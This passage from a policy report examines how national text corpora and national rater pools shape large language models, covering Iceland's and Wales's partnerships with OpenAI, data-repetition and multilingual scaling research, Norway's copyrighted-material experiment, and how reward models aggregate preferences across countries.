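Miðeind's experiments also revealed a problem that more text alone would not have solved. A language model processes text as numbered word fragments from a vocabulary that its developer fixes before training. Most vocabularies favour English, so an Icelandic sentence breaks into more pieces than an English one and takes more computation to process. Miðeind reported this to OpenAI, along with poor support for rare letters. The ministry credits the exchange with helping to improve support for many languages, especially in GPT-4o, for which OpenAI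 adopted a larger and more multilingual vocabulary.

### How well the models handle Icelandic

Miðeind's *Icelandic LLM leaderboard* compares models on six tests, four of which appear below with scores out of 100. In the common-sense test, the model fills a blank in a sentence from two choices. In the error-detection test, it judges whether each of 200 sentences contains a mistake. Guessing scores about 50 on both. The inflection test requires the correct forms of 300 pairs of adjectives and nouns, and the culture test has about 1,900 questions based on Icelandic Wikipedia.

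| Model | Developer | Common sense | Error detection | Inflection | Culture and history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | OpenAI | 52.0 | 52.0 | 39.1 | 15.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 85.9 | 60.5 | 76.6 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 85.4 | 68.0 | 87.8 | 38.0 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 94.4 | 71.5 | 95.2 | 45.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | Anthropic | 55.1 | 52.5 | 55.2 | 21.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 91.3 | 72.5 | 88.8 | 45.2 |
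| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 92.8 | 71.5 | 90.8 | 52.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 81.4 | 59.0 | 68.5 | 29.2 |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models both improved greatly. Claude's scores rose from 55 to 91 on common sense and from 55 to 89 on inflection, although Anthropic had no published agreement over Icelandic data. Google had none either, and its Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest score on culture and history. A developer evidently did not need a deal with Iceland to reach this level.

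The Icelandic data may still be useful. Anthropic and Google could have trained on the same openly licensed text, but they don't disclose enough to show whether they did. DeepSeek R1 could have used it too, yet it inflects words much less reliably than the other recent models, so free data doesn't guarantee good Icelandic. To measure the effect of Iceland's contribution, OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without it, and the company has published no such comparison.

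The tests also have faults. For *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues had three specialists check samples from most of the public Icelandic tests. The specialists found no severely flawed items in the common-sense test, which people had translated and adapted. But in Miðeind's science test, which is machine-translated and not in the table, only 55 per cent of the sampled items were valid, and one item had turned Louis Pasteur into "Louis Guðmundsson". On the error-detection test, one percentage point is two sentences, so the small differences among the best models mean nothing. OpenAI's GPT-4o marks the answers on culture and history and might favour its own family of models, although Arnardóttir, Einarsson and colleagues found in *WikiQA-IS* that its marks agreed well with people's.

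Translation provides a check that does not depend on Miðeind's tests. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) reports results from the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation, where professional annotators marked the errors in each translation. From English into Icelandic, a human translator ranked first, Gemini 2.5 Pro second and Miðeind's own system, Erlendur, third. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was just behind Erlendur, and the difference was not statistically significant.

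*Miðeind at WMT25 General Machine Translation Task and Terminology Translation Task* (Ingólfsdóttir, Jónsson and colleagues, 2025) explains that Miðeind built Erlendur on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and moved it to Gemini 2.5 Pro after seeing the preliminary results. Although Miðeind had helped OpenAI with Icelandic, it found models from OpenAI's competitors better suited to this task.

Miðeind also found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote better Icelandic than the newer Claude 4 models. A developer's newer models can be worse at a small language even when they are better at most other things. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still could not produce the Icelandic closing quotation mark, so Miðeind had it write French quotation marks and converted them afterwards.

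By 2025 the leading models understood Icelandic much better than they wrote it. In *Icelandic Math Eval*, by Einarsson, Haraldsson and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 solved between 81 and 93 per cent of the problems from Icelandic mathematics competitions. But Ingólfsdóttir and colleagues still found ungrammatical sentences and invented words in models' Icelandic, and Miðeind ran Erlendur's translations through a separate grammar corrector. In *An Icelandic Linguistic Benchmark for Large Language Models*, Ármannsson, Ingimundarson and Sigurðsson (2025) also found that models could improve on a grammar test that native speakers wrote by hand. Developers have since released several newer generations of models.

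### What Iceland received

Iceland received better Icelandic in models that anyone can use. Miðeind planned to use GPT-4 in its voice assistant, Embla, and Icelandic companies could offer customers a chatbot in their own language. The published accounts do not mention a data centre, chips or payment to the state, or any promise by OpenAI to maintain a particular standard of Icelandic.

The government could not have charged much for the text, because it had already given it away. Its licences allow OpenAI's competitors to use the programme's data on the same terms. Researchers still use the data too. *Beyond IceBERT* (2026) reports on new models for analysing Icelandic text, some of them trained on the Icelandic Gigaword Corpus, one of the country's open collections. OpenAI could not simply download the volunteers' work or Miðeind's advice. These probably gave Iceland more leverage than the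 corpus did, since OpenAI would need them again for each new model.

Iceland is a doubtful case of trading data for AI access. The state offered its resources to get Icelandic into foreign products, but it would have published most of the text anyway.

Giving the data away suited the government's aim of getting Icelandic into every product that people use, because an exclusive deal with one company would have discouraged the others. The home market is also too small for many developers to pay to serve it. But this approach leaves Iceland dependent on companies that have promised it very little.

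Icelanders were debating that dependence in 2026. Logi Einarsson, the culture minister, defined AI sovereignty as a nation's ability to develop, host and influence AI, according to *Við þurfum ekki að kaupa gervigreindarfullveldið að utan* ("We don't need to buy AI sovereignty from abroad"; Hafsteinn Einarsson, 2026). By that definition, the work with OpenAI gave Iceland some influence but no ability to develop or host a model. In *Opinber gögn eru þjóðarauðlind*, Arnþórsson (2026) calls public data a national resource and argues that the state should build its own language model. The state could still do so with the open text, but it can't take back the copies that foreign developers already have. In October a government-appointed group made 69 proposals on AI, including some on language technology, data and copyright (Iceland Review, *Iceland AI Report Sets Out 69 Proposals for Schools,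 Language and Government*, 2026).

### The Welsh agreement

The Welsh Government announced a data partnership with OpenAI on 25 June 2024, in *ChatGPT learns Welsh* (2024). Wales has roughly 875,000 Welsh speakers, more than twice Iceland's population, and its government hopes to reach a million by 2050. Like Iceland, Wales had already paid for language resources. Government Transformation's *New Welsh government language partnership with OpenAI* reports the minister's statement that the government had spent £2.5 million on Welsh language technology since 2018.

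The partners planned to build open archives of Welsh data, so Wales was not selling exclusive access either. Indeg (2024) reports in *AI and the Welsh language*, a post on a Welsh Government blog, that by December 2024 they had concentrated on sharing open data, and that OpenAI had used its models to transcribe Welsh handwriting with the National Library of Wales. The government was still analysing the results. Accurate transcription would help the library's readers and turn manuscripts into text that a model could learn from.

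Neither the announcement nor the later post mentions computing infrastructure, ratings of answers by Welsh speakers, or a test like Miðeind's. Without a test, the government has no good way to tell whether the partnership has improved ChatGPT's Welsh. Even a clear improvement would be hard to attribute to the partnership, since Microsoft, which has its own agreement with the Welsh Government, added Welsh to its Copilot assistant in the same year.

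## What a national corpus changes in the training data

How much a national corpus changes a leading model depends on how many times the developer trains the model on it and how much of its text would have been in the training data anyway.

### How often a model sees each language

Developers count text in tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Suppose the 4 billion words that Iceland shared with OpenAI make 10 billion tokens, and a training run uses 30 trillion. (Meta has reported using more than 30 trillion tokens of text, images and video, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft are teaming up with Harvard's libraries* (O'Brien, 2025).) If the developer used every token once, the Icelandic text would make up 0.033 per cent of the training data.

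Many developers give small languages more weight than that. They raise each language's share of the available text to a power, α, between 0 and 1, and then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. With two languages whose shares of the text are p₁ and p₂, the first language's share of training is:

q₁ = p₁^α ÷ (p₁^α + p₂^α)

If α is 1, each language keeps its natural share, and if α is 0, all languages get equal shares. In the example, p₁ is 0.000333 and p₂, the share of all other text counted as one language, is 0.999667. With α at 0.7, p₁^α is 0.00368 and p₂^α is 0.99977, so q₁ is 0.00367, or 0.37 per cent. That share is 110 billion tokens, but the corpus has only 10 billion, so the model trains on it 11 times.

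| α | Share of training | Tokens processed | Passes over the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.033% | 10 billion | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.37% | 110 billion | 11 |
| 0.3 | 8.3% | 2.5 trillion | about 250 |

Treating the other languages as one exaggerates the effect, because in practice the sampling also raises the shares of other small languages. If English has half of the text and fifty other languages have about 1 per cent each, the national language gets only 0.14 per cent of training with α at 0.7, or about 4 passes over its text. With α at 0.3 it gets 0.67 per cent, or about 20 passes.

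Published values of α vary a lot. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, used about 0.3 in many experiments. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026), which covers South-East Asian languages, used about 0.83, which cut English from 94.3 to 89.7 per cent of the text. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss open model, describes leaving every language in its main web dataset at its natural frequency, equivalent to an α of 1.

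A developer can also limit the number of passes directly. *UniMax* (2023) divides training as evenly as possible among languages, but caps the number of passes through each language's text. *Olmix* (2026) tests a limit of four passes when choosing a mixture of sources. Under that limit, the national corpus could supply at most 40 billion tokens, or 0.13 per cent of training.

### When further passes stop helping

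A second pass over a text teaches a model almost as much as new text would, but later passes teach it less and less. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained about 400 models to measure this decline in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). One model with 8.7 billion parameters (weights) made four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5 per cent higher than that of a model trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

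They fitted a formula for how much new text the repeated text is worth:

effective data = U + 15U × (1 − e^(−R/15))

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of passes after the first. For the 10-billion-token corpus, 11 passes mean training on 110 billion tokens, which is worth about 83 billion new ones, so repetition is still a good use of computing power. But 250 passes mean processing 2.5 trillion tokens for the benefit of only 160 billion new ones, and most of the computing power would be wasted.

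Even this is too optimistic for heavy repetition, because under the formula, extra passes can never do harm. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that in about a quarter of the cases they could compare, a model trained on repeated text ended up with a higher loss than one that had gone through the same text once. The best number of passes over a fixed corpus also fell with model size, from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

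Those models trained only on the repeated text, whereas a national corpus would be a small part of a much larger mixture. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, tested such mixtures in more than 2,000 training runs, combining a limited amount of German, French or Swahili with plentiful English. The supply of new English text kept the models from merely memorising the scarce language, and the best results came from as many as 15 to 20 passes over the scarce text. The best number of passes was higher for longer training runs and lower for larger models.

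Sedova and colleagues' language experiments used at most 1 billion scarce tokens and models of up to 805 million parameters. A national corpus could be ten times larger and the model hundreds of times larger. A larger corpus can probably be repeated more times, as *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) reports for datasets of 0.2 to 2 billion tokens, but a larger model reduces the number of useful passes. Eleven passes therefore look reasonable for the example corpus, and 250 look far too many.

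Heavy repetition could also make the model worse at everything else. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), a repeated set of documents made up a tenth of the training text, close to the national corpus's 8.3 per cent share when α is 0.3. At the most damaging number of repeats, the largest model did no better than one trained with two-thirds of the computing power and no repetition.

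Developers often choose the mixture by training small models first, which can mislead them about how much of a scarce corpus to include. A short trial may go through the corpus once where the full run would go through it twenty times, so a large share looks harmless in the trial. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) reports that such trials missed the best share for a scarce source by 65 to 85 percentage points. When the trials repeated the text as often as the full run would, the error fell to between 5 and 15 points. The study used Wikipedia and medical text as its scarce sources, but the same mistake could easily happen with a small language's corpus.

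New text is therefore worth more to a government than extra training passes over text it already has. If a government has 10 billion tokens ready and another 10 billion in undigitised newspapers, scanning the newspapers would improve the model more than persuading the developer to double the number of passes over the ready text.

### Help from related languages, and the cost of adding one

A model also learns a language partly from other languages. Swedish text teaches it many words and sentence patterns that it can reuse in Norwegian. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured this in 774 training runs with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. Their formula predicts a model's loss, L, in one target language:

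L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of effective data. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and its data became, and the experiments determine A, B, a and b. Loss falls as the model or its data grows, but each further increase lowers it by less.

Earlier formulas had the same shape. Longpre and colleagues changed how to count the data:

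D = S(target language) + τ₁S(language 1) + τ₂S(language 2) + τ₃S(language 3) + τ₀S(all other text)

S discounts repeated passes over the data along the same kind of curve that Muennighoff and colleagues used. Each τ is the value of a token in another language relative to a token in the target language. If τ for Danish were 0.2 and the target were Norwegian, 100 billion tokens of Danish would count as 20 billion tokens of Norwegian. Longpre and colleagues tested the formula on language mixtures they had not used to fit it. It explained 82 per cent of the variation in loss, compared with 66 per cent without the separate terms for the three helper languages.

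They also scored pairs of languages by training a model on equal parts of both languages and comparing it with a model trained on the target language alone. A score of zero means that the two-language model needed twice as many tokens to do equally well, so the other language neither helped nor hurt. English was among the five most helpful languages for 19 of 30 languages. Pairs with the same script averaged −0.23 and pairs with different scripts −0.39, so adding a second language hurt on average, but less when the two shared a script. Swedish and Norwegian helped each other. Urdu and Pashto scored badly in every pairing.

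Training on a related language helps most when the target language has very little text. Foroutan and colleagues trained models on a group of Slavic languages together with English, Russian or both. English and Russian were about equally useful when they made up no more than half of the training text. When they made up 60 per cent or more, leaving less text in the smaller languages, Russian was slightly better. Using both worked best. A country whose language has no large relative, or has its own script, can therefore expect less benefit from text in other languages and gains more from supplying its own.

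The developer may worry that a new language will make the model worse at the others, an effect known as the curse of multilinguality. Longpre and colleagues estimated it with a second formula, in which K is the number of languages and D is now the amount of text in each:

L = L∞ + A × K^φ/N^a + B × K^ψ/D^b

They found φ to be 0.11, so a model must be somewhat larger to cover more languages. They found ψ to be −0.04, so each language needs slightly less text of its own because it learns from the rest. To serve four times as many languages equally well, a developer needs 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total text, which together take about 3.8 times the computing power. By the same rule, going from 100 languages to 101 takes about 1 per cent more computing power. That figure is a rough guide, because the rule assumes that all languages get equal shares of training.

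Foroutan and colleagues found almost no such harm. They kept English at 40 per cent of training and increased the number of other languages from 25 to 400. With natural shares, the English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. With α at about 0.3, it rose slightly, from 2.675 to 2.707, which they attribute partly to the poor quality of the text available in very small languages. The difference from ATLAS probably comes from the sampling, because languages added at their natural frequency take up hardly any of the training, far less than they would with equal shares. Adding a clean national corpus for a few passes should therefore do very little harm to the model's performance for speakers of other languages.

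A government could also train a model on the corpus, either from scratch or by continuing the training of an existing one. For models with 2 billion parameters, Longpre and colleagues found that starting from an existing multilingual model was better for training budgets below about 144 billion tokens, and starting from scratch was better above 283 billion. Eleven passes over the example corpus come to 110 billion tokens, so continuing from an existing model would be better.

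### The Norwegian library experiment

Norway has tested what a national collection adds to a model. In late 2023, organisations representing Norwegian publishers complained to the government that developers were training on their books and newspapers, and asked for compensation. The culture ministry asked the National Library to find out how much such material contributed to a model's performance. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

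Publishers in Norway must deposit their work with the library, which has digitised almost every Norwegian book and about 85 per cent of the country's newspapers. The researchers built two datasets. The smaller had 40 billion words of web pages, government documents, computer code and older books and newspapers. The larger had 82 billion words, including 27 billion from books and newspapers that publishers control.

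The researchers trained four main models with 7 billion parameters each. Two started from scratch, one on each dataset, and the other two started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mostly on English. All four trained on about 256 billion tokens, so the models with the larger dataset saw more unique text but did not train for longer. The researchers then tested them on 28 tasks in Norwegian, grouped into nine skills. The table shows five of the skills, each scored out of 100, and the total for all nine.

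| Skill | From nothing, without publishers' text | From nothing, with it | From Mistral, without publishers' text | From Mistral, with it | Mistral before Norwegian training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian language | 38.3 | 47.6 | 49.5 | 48.5 | 31.5 |
| Summarising | 32.5 | 41.0 | 35.9 | 36.1 | 10.1 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 69.5 | 77.1 | 88.2 | 86.6 | 88.4 |
| World knowledge | 41.1 | 43.4 | 53.3 | 51.5 | 58.9 |
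| Fairness and truthfulness | 53.5 | 51.0 | 51.3 | 54.6 | 64.9 |
| Total of nine skills | 414.0 | 441.8 | 480.3 | 483.0 | 448.0 |

The larger dataset raised the total by 6.7 per cent for models trained from scratch, but by only 0.6 per cent for those that started from Mistral. De la Rosa and colleagues say further tests are needed to establish whether the smaller difference is real. They suggest that Mistral may already have learned so much that additional text made little difference, or that it may already have been trained on similar Norwegian material. Its developer has not disclosed enough to settle the question.

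A company such as OpenAI or Google is closer to the second case, since it has already trained its models on trillions of tokens, including whatever Norwegian is on the web. The 0.6 per cent is therefore probably a better guide to what a national library would add to a leading model, at least for a language with as much text online as Norwegian. A language with little text online could gain much more.

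The 6.7 per cent also reflects material that did not come from the publishers. To keep the balance between languages, the researchers added about 15 billion words from other sources to the larger dataset, mostly foreign text and code. These made up more than a third of the extra words.

The team also took the model trained from scratch on the smaller dataset and trained it further on different parts of the collection. Newspapers raised its total score by 6.4 per cent and non-fiction books by 3.2 per cent, but fiction lowered it by 1.4 per cent. The comparison makes all three look somewhat better than they are, because the original model had no further training of any kind. Still, newspapers did better than books despite having half as many words. Fiction made the model's writing more varied, and the tests hardly measured storytelling, so the lower score doesn't show that fiction is useless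 as training data.

After a short round of post-training on nearly 5,000 written instructions with model answers, the larger dataset's advantage for models trained from scratch fell from 6.7 to 2.9 per cent. An unplanned test also weakened the case for more data. When they saw the results, some rights holders objected to the release of models trained on their newspapers, even though these were in the smaller dataset. The team trained new models without those newspapers, about 1 billion words, and the new versions performed as well as the originals.

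### Fluency, local knowledge and values

The clearest benefit of adding text in a language the model writes badly is better grammar. In Norway, adding the publishers' text to the training data of a model trained from scratch raised its score for Norwegian language by 9 points. Mistral's score rose by 18 points after training on the smaller dataset, and adding the publishers' text did not raise it further. A larger archive may do little for the grammar of a model that already writes the language well.

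Local knowledge can keep improving after that. In *Reading the News*, Borggren, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2026) continued training Ministral 3, a recent 8-billion-parameter model, on articles that the Swedish publisher Bonnier News had published since 1991. The cleaned archive had 8.5 billion tokens, nearly the size of the corpus in the earlier example, and training covered it the equivalent of four times. In the best version, the score on questions about Sweden rose from 20.6 to 42.2, and the score on a separate test based on general-knowledge quizzes rose from 60.1 to 71.4.

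Training on the archive lowered the model's average score on seven existing Swedish tests, which cover skills such as reading comprehension and common sense. The average fell from 58.7 to 57.4 when training adjusted only a small set of added weights. When training changed all of the model's weights, the average fell to 45.9, although the model still learned the Swedish facts. A government could therefore conclude that the archive did harm or that it was a great success, depending on whether it used the existing tests or the questions about Sweden.

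In trials with a smaller model, training on news articles alone made the model worse even at newspaper work such as writing headlines and summaries, lowering its average score on those tasks from 39.7 to 37.0. When Borggren and colleagues mixed in code, English and other Swedish text, each at a tenth of the total, the average rose to 41.5. An archive's value therefore depends partly on the other data it is combined with, which the developer has to supply.

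*Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) also links local knowledge to the amount of training text. It examines what OLMo-7B, an English-centred model with public training data, wrote about food and clothing in 110 cultures. The model named more items that it had evidently memorised from texts about a culture when that culture appeared often in the data, and it named no such items for some rare cultures. This is a correlation, but together with the Swedish experiment it makes a good case that an archive can teach a model facts about a country.

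Training on one country's text can also make a model lose other knowledge, even as its command of the language improves. In the Norwegian results, Mistral's world-knowledge score, which covers general as well as Norwegian facts, fell from 58.9 to 53.3 after training on the smaller Norwegian dataset.

There is much less evidence that a larger national corpus changes a model's values. The Policy Center for the New South's *Internationally Fragmented Data Could Lead to Geopolitically Antagonistic AI* (2026) argues that models trained on nationally approved datasets could reproduce national worldviews and prejudices about other peoples. That is plausible, especially if the text contains a lot of state propaganda, but the paper does not test it.

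Comparing finished models can't show whether their values come from the training text or from post-training. *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, gives less importance to power and achievement than ChatGPT and Gemini do, and suggests that Chinese-language training text may be the reason. But DeepSeek's developer also used different raters, rules and example answers in post-training. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) finds that models reflect the values of the societies that built them. Its explanation, also a conjecture, is that post-training is the more likely source, because the web is too large and varied for developers to have skewed it much.

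To test properly whether a national corpus changes a model's values, researchers would need to train the same model with and without the corpus, give both versions the same post-training, and then ask them about matters such as family duty or obedience to authority. The Norwegian researchers had suitable pairs of models but did not ask such questions. Their closest measure combined social bias with resistance to common misconceptions. With the publishers' text, the score was 2.5 points lower in one pair and 3.4 points higher in the other. An archive might shift a model's values, but a government that hands one over for that purpose is guessing that it will.

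### Where training text comes from, and what developers discard

Most training text comes from automated copies of the web, and developers often know little about its origins. Greg Leppert, who runs a Harvard project that prepares library collections for AI, told O'Brien that much AI training data "has not come from original sources". Harvard's release can be traced to the volumes it was scanned from. It has nearly a million books in 254 languages, but its 242 billion tokens would be only 0.8 per cent of a 30-trillion-token training run.

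*Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer et al., 2022), an audit of 205 public web-text datasets for individual languages, found at least 15 with no usable text. Some files labelled as a small language were in another language or were not language at all. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (Longpre et al., 2024), an audit of nearly 4,000 public datasets, found that the number of languages and countries in them had grown, but their relative representation had not improved significantly since 2013. Such audits cannot cover the private datasets behind the leading commercial models.

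These findings help a government that has a national corpus to offer. A library can state who wrote each text, when and in which language, information that web text in small languages tends to lack. *FineWeb2* (2025), a paper on a large public dataset, explains that developers have well-tested tools for cleaning text in major languages, while in smaller ones even identifying the language can be difficult. The Apertus developers applied their quality filters to only 20 major languages because the others had too little text to discard any.

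Cleaning can remove a large part of what a country supplies. Borggren and colleagues started with 21.7 million Swedish articles and kept 14.6 million after removing near-copies, damaged files and other poor material. In Norway, cleaning cut the publishers' newspapers from 14.3 billion words to 9.1 billion, and a collection of documents from public bodies from 7.5 billion to 1.7 billion. These researchers wanted to use as much of the material as they could. A commercial developer with filters designed for English web pages might discard more and mistake dialect or old spelling for errors.

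A developer can also keep the text without giving it extra weight. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), which describes a small multilingual model, compared α values of about 0.7 and 0.3. The lower value improved results for the smallest language but worsened them for major ones. The developers prioritized the major languages and gave the small ones no boost. *MiniLingua* (2025), which describes a small model for European languages, reports the best results from using more high-quality text and leaving the balance between languages unchanged.

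Both decisions were reasonable for the developers who made them, and a company that received a national archive could make the same ones. If the contract only allowed the company to train on the archive, it could still filter out half of the text and use the rest once.

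## Whose ratings shape a model's answers

Ratings are much scarcer than text, so one country can supply a far larger share of the ratings than of the text. The largest open multilingual collection of ratings, which Meta published in 2025, has 233,319 comparisons. The typical contributor made 67, so 350 more people each making that many would enlarge the collection by about a tenth. Commercial developers probably hold much larger private collections, but a few thousand comparisons on a topic that other raters rarely covered could still change how a model answers.

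### Where the feedback comes from

Developers hire paid annotators through contractors and online work platforms, and publish little about where these people live, though open datasets give a partial picture. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 115 annotators produced the 169,352 English-language comparisons in an early Anthropic dataset. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports that workers outside the United States and Britain on Prolific, a platform that many researchers use, are mostly in Europe and North America. For a test in *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) used 31 to 40 people in each of three countries, but could not find enough Prolific workers in Malaysia or Zimbabwe to include them. A government could change this source of feedback more than any other, because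 it can recruit people the platforms don't reach.

Users also give feedback when they click a thumbs-up, pick between two drafts or rephrase a question that the model misunderstood. They live in very different places from Prolific's workers. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in January 2026, with the most in the United States, India and Brazil, according to OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026). If developers trained on reactions in proportion to each country's users, Indians and Brazilians would have a lot of influence, but the companies don't disclose how much weight they give these reactions. A deal that brings in more users may not bring in more feedback for training. Estonia has put ChatGPT Edu into every secondary school, and more than 60 per cent of teachers there use it weekly, but by default OpenAI doesn't train on conversations from education accounts.

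Volunteers, such as the 40 Icelanders who corrected GPT-4's drafts, are cheap for a government to organise, but people who volunteer for a language campaign are unlikely to be representative of the country.

Public consultations and AI raters both influence a model through its written rules, which the raters apply to draft answers. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. A national deal would affect this source of influence only if the developer adopted different rules for that country. OpenAI has suggested that future work could define several sets of defaults for different value systems, but it has not promised such a set to any government.

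How a government should choose its raters depends on what they are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that raters may extend the designers' own judgement, supply evidence about some fact, or have authority, as representatives of the population, to decide what a model should do. Ten experienced editors may judge whether a sentence is good Icelandic better than a thousand randomly chosen citizens, because that is mostly a matter of evidence. The editors have no special standing to decide whether a grown daughter should defer to her parents, so a developer that wanted the country's view on that would need a representative sample.

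### How a reward model turns choices into scores

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, explains that it treats each choice as a noisy sign of an answer's underlying strength. If s(X) and s(Y) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a rater prefers X is:

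P(X over Y) = e^s(X) ÷ (e^s(X) + e^s(Y)) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s(X) − s(Y)))

The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores. If the gap is zero, the formula predicts an even split, and if X scores 1 point higher, it predicts that 73 per cent of raters will prefer X. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. When many people have compared the same two answers and a share p of them preferred X, the best-fitting gap is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)).

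Suppose group A prefers X to Y 70 per cent of the time, and group B only 10 per cent of the time. If B supplies 5 per cent of the ratings, the pooled preference for X is:

0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.67

The gap is then 0.71 in favour of X, compared with 0.85 from A's ratings alone, so B's strong preference for Y has little effect. The result reverses only if B supplies more than one third of the ratings, since (0.70 − 0.50) ÷ (0.70 − 0.10) = 1/3.

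The main model then exaggerates the majority's preference, because training rewards it for choosing the higher-scoring answer every time. The penalty for drifting from the starting model limits this. With a penalty of strength β, training ideally multiplies the odds of giving X instead of Y by e^(gap ÷ β). The last column of the table assumes that the model initially gave each answer half the time and that β is 0.1.

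| B's share of ratings | Pooled preference for X | Score gap | How often the trained model gives X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 0.85 | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 67% | 0.71 | 99.9% |
| 20% | 58% | 0.32 | 96% |
| 33.3% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 40% | 46% | −0.16 | 17% |

Quadrupling B's share from 5 to 20 per cent therefore has very little effect, while doubling it from 20 to 40 per cent has a very large one. The threshold also depends on how strongly A prefers X. If A preferred X only 55 per cent of the time, B would need 11 per cent of the ratings to win. A small country's ratings are most likely to change an answer when most other raters are nearly indifferent.

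With more than two answers, the formula acts as a voting rule that nobody chose. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) explains that it is equivalent to a Borda count, which ranks each option by how often it beats the others. Suppose 60 raters rank three answers X, Y, Z and the other 40 rank them Y, Z, X. X beats each rival by 60 to 40, so it wins 60 per cent of its comparisons. Y loses to X but beats Z by 100 to 0, so it wins 70 per cent and gets the highest score. Without Z, X would have won. Whoever writes the candidate answers can therefore affect the result as much as the raters do.

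In theory, the loss to users can be very large. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) constructs cases in which the best answer gives people an average benefit of one third, on a fixed scale, while the average benefit of the answer RLHF selects shrinks towards zero as the number of candidates grows. This worst-case proof doesn't show how much real users lose. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that pooling gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences when groups disagree.

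### Why a separate language helps

A reward model's input includes the question as well as the answer, so it can learn to score the same advice differently in different languages. If group B are Icelanders, they may supply 5 per cent of all ratings but nearly all the ratings of answers in Icelandic. The best-fitting gap for questions in Icelandic is then about −2.2, so Y scores much higher.

The separation is incomplete, because the same weights handle every language and what a model learns in English affects its answers in other languages. *Hidden Consensus* (2026), a paper about Malaysia, cites evidence that models' answers may stay close to the norms of English-speaking cultures even when people don't ask in English, and that RLHF can strengthen this tendency.

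English speakers in Lagos or Manila have even less protection. A Nigerian who asks in English whether to lend money to a cousin may use the same words as someone in Chicago. Unless the question mentions Nigeria, or the developer tells the model where the user is, the reward model cannot distinguish the two, and the Nigerian raters are group B, with 5 per cent of the vote. The same applies to Portuguese speakers in Angola, whom Brazilians greatly outnumber.

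Telling a trained model the user's country doesn't solve this. When Agarwal and colleagues did so with a small Llama model from Meta, its answers moved towards the country's measured values by only 1.4 to 6.3 per cent, a change that was not statistically significant. It could work better if the ratings used in training were also labelled with the rater's country, because the model could then learn how its answers should differ by country. A government that organises English-speaking raters would gain little if the developer removed those labels.

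### What people in different countries choose

PRISM, the dataset that Kirk and colleagues collected in late 2023, was the first to link ratings of many models to detailed profiles of the raters. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, talked to 21 models about subjects they chose, including their values and topics controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered each opening message. The participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

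The ranking of the models depended on where the raters were from. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among Americans, a Llama model was seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B was seven places higher in Africa. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since Kirk and colleagues found that rankings from any 100 people were noisy. All the participants spoke English, and the sample leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

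They then tested what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew 100 people from the American sample, found the model those people rated highest, and checked how much the rest liked it. When all 100 were men, the chosen model tended to suit other people less well than when the 100 were representative. When all 100 were white, it suited the population slightly better on average but suited non-white Americans less well. The most popular model was the favourite of only 45 per cent of Americans, even when they compared it with just three others. These models are now very old, and the experiment involved choosing among finished models, not retraining them.

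Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, ran a larger survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples. Each person saw 20 everyday questions in a local language and chose among four answers, three of which the researchers selected to reflect different values. For example, someone who mentions a recent loss might be told that faith will give them strength, or that healing takes time. Most questions contrasted either traditional values with secular ones or an emphasis on security with an emphasis on self-expression.

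Every country had many people on both sides of each contrast. Almost all of the 21 models that answered the same questions in English gave secular and self-expressive answers, and the models matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences. Their answers leaned the same way, though less strongly, in French, Italian and Portuguese. In Hindi, some models gave more traditional and security-minded answers, so changing the language can already make some difference.

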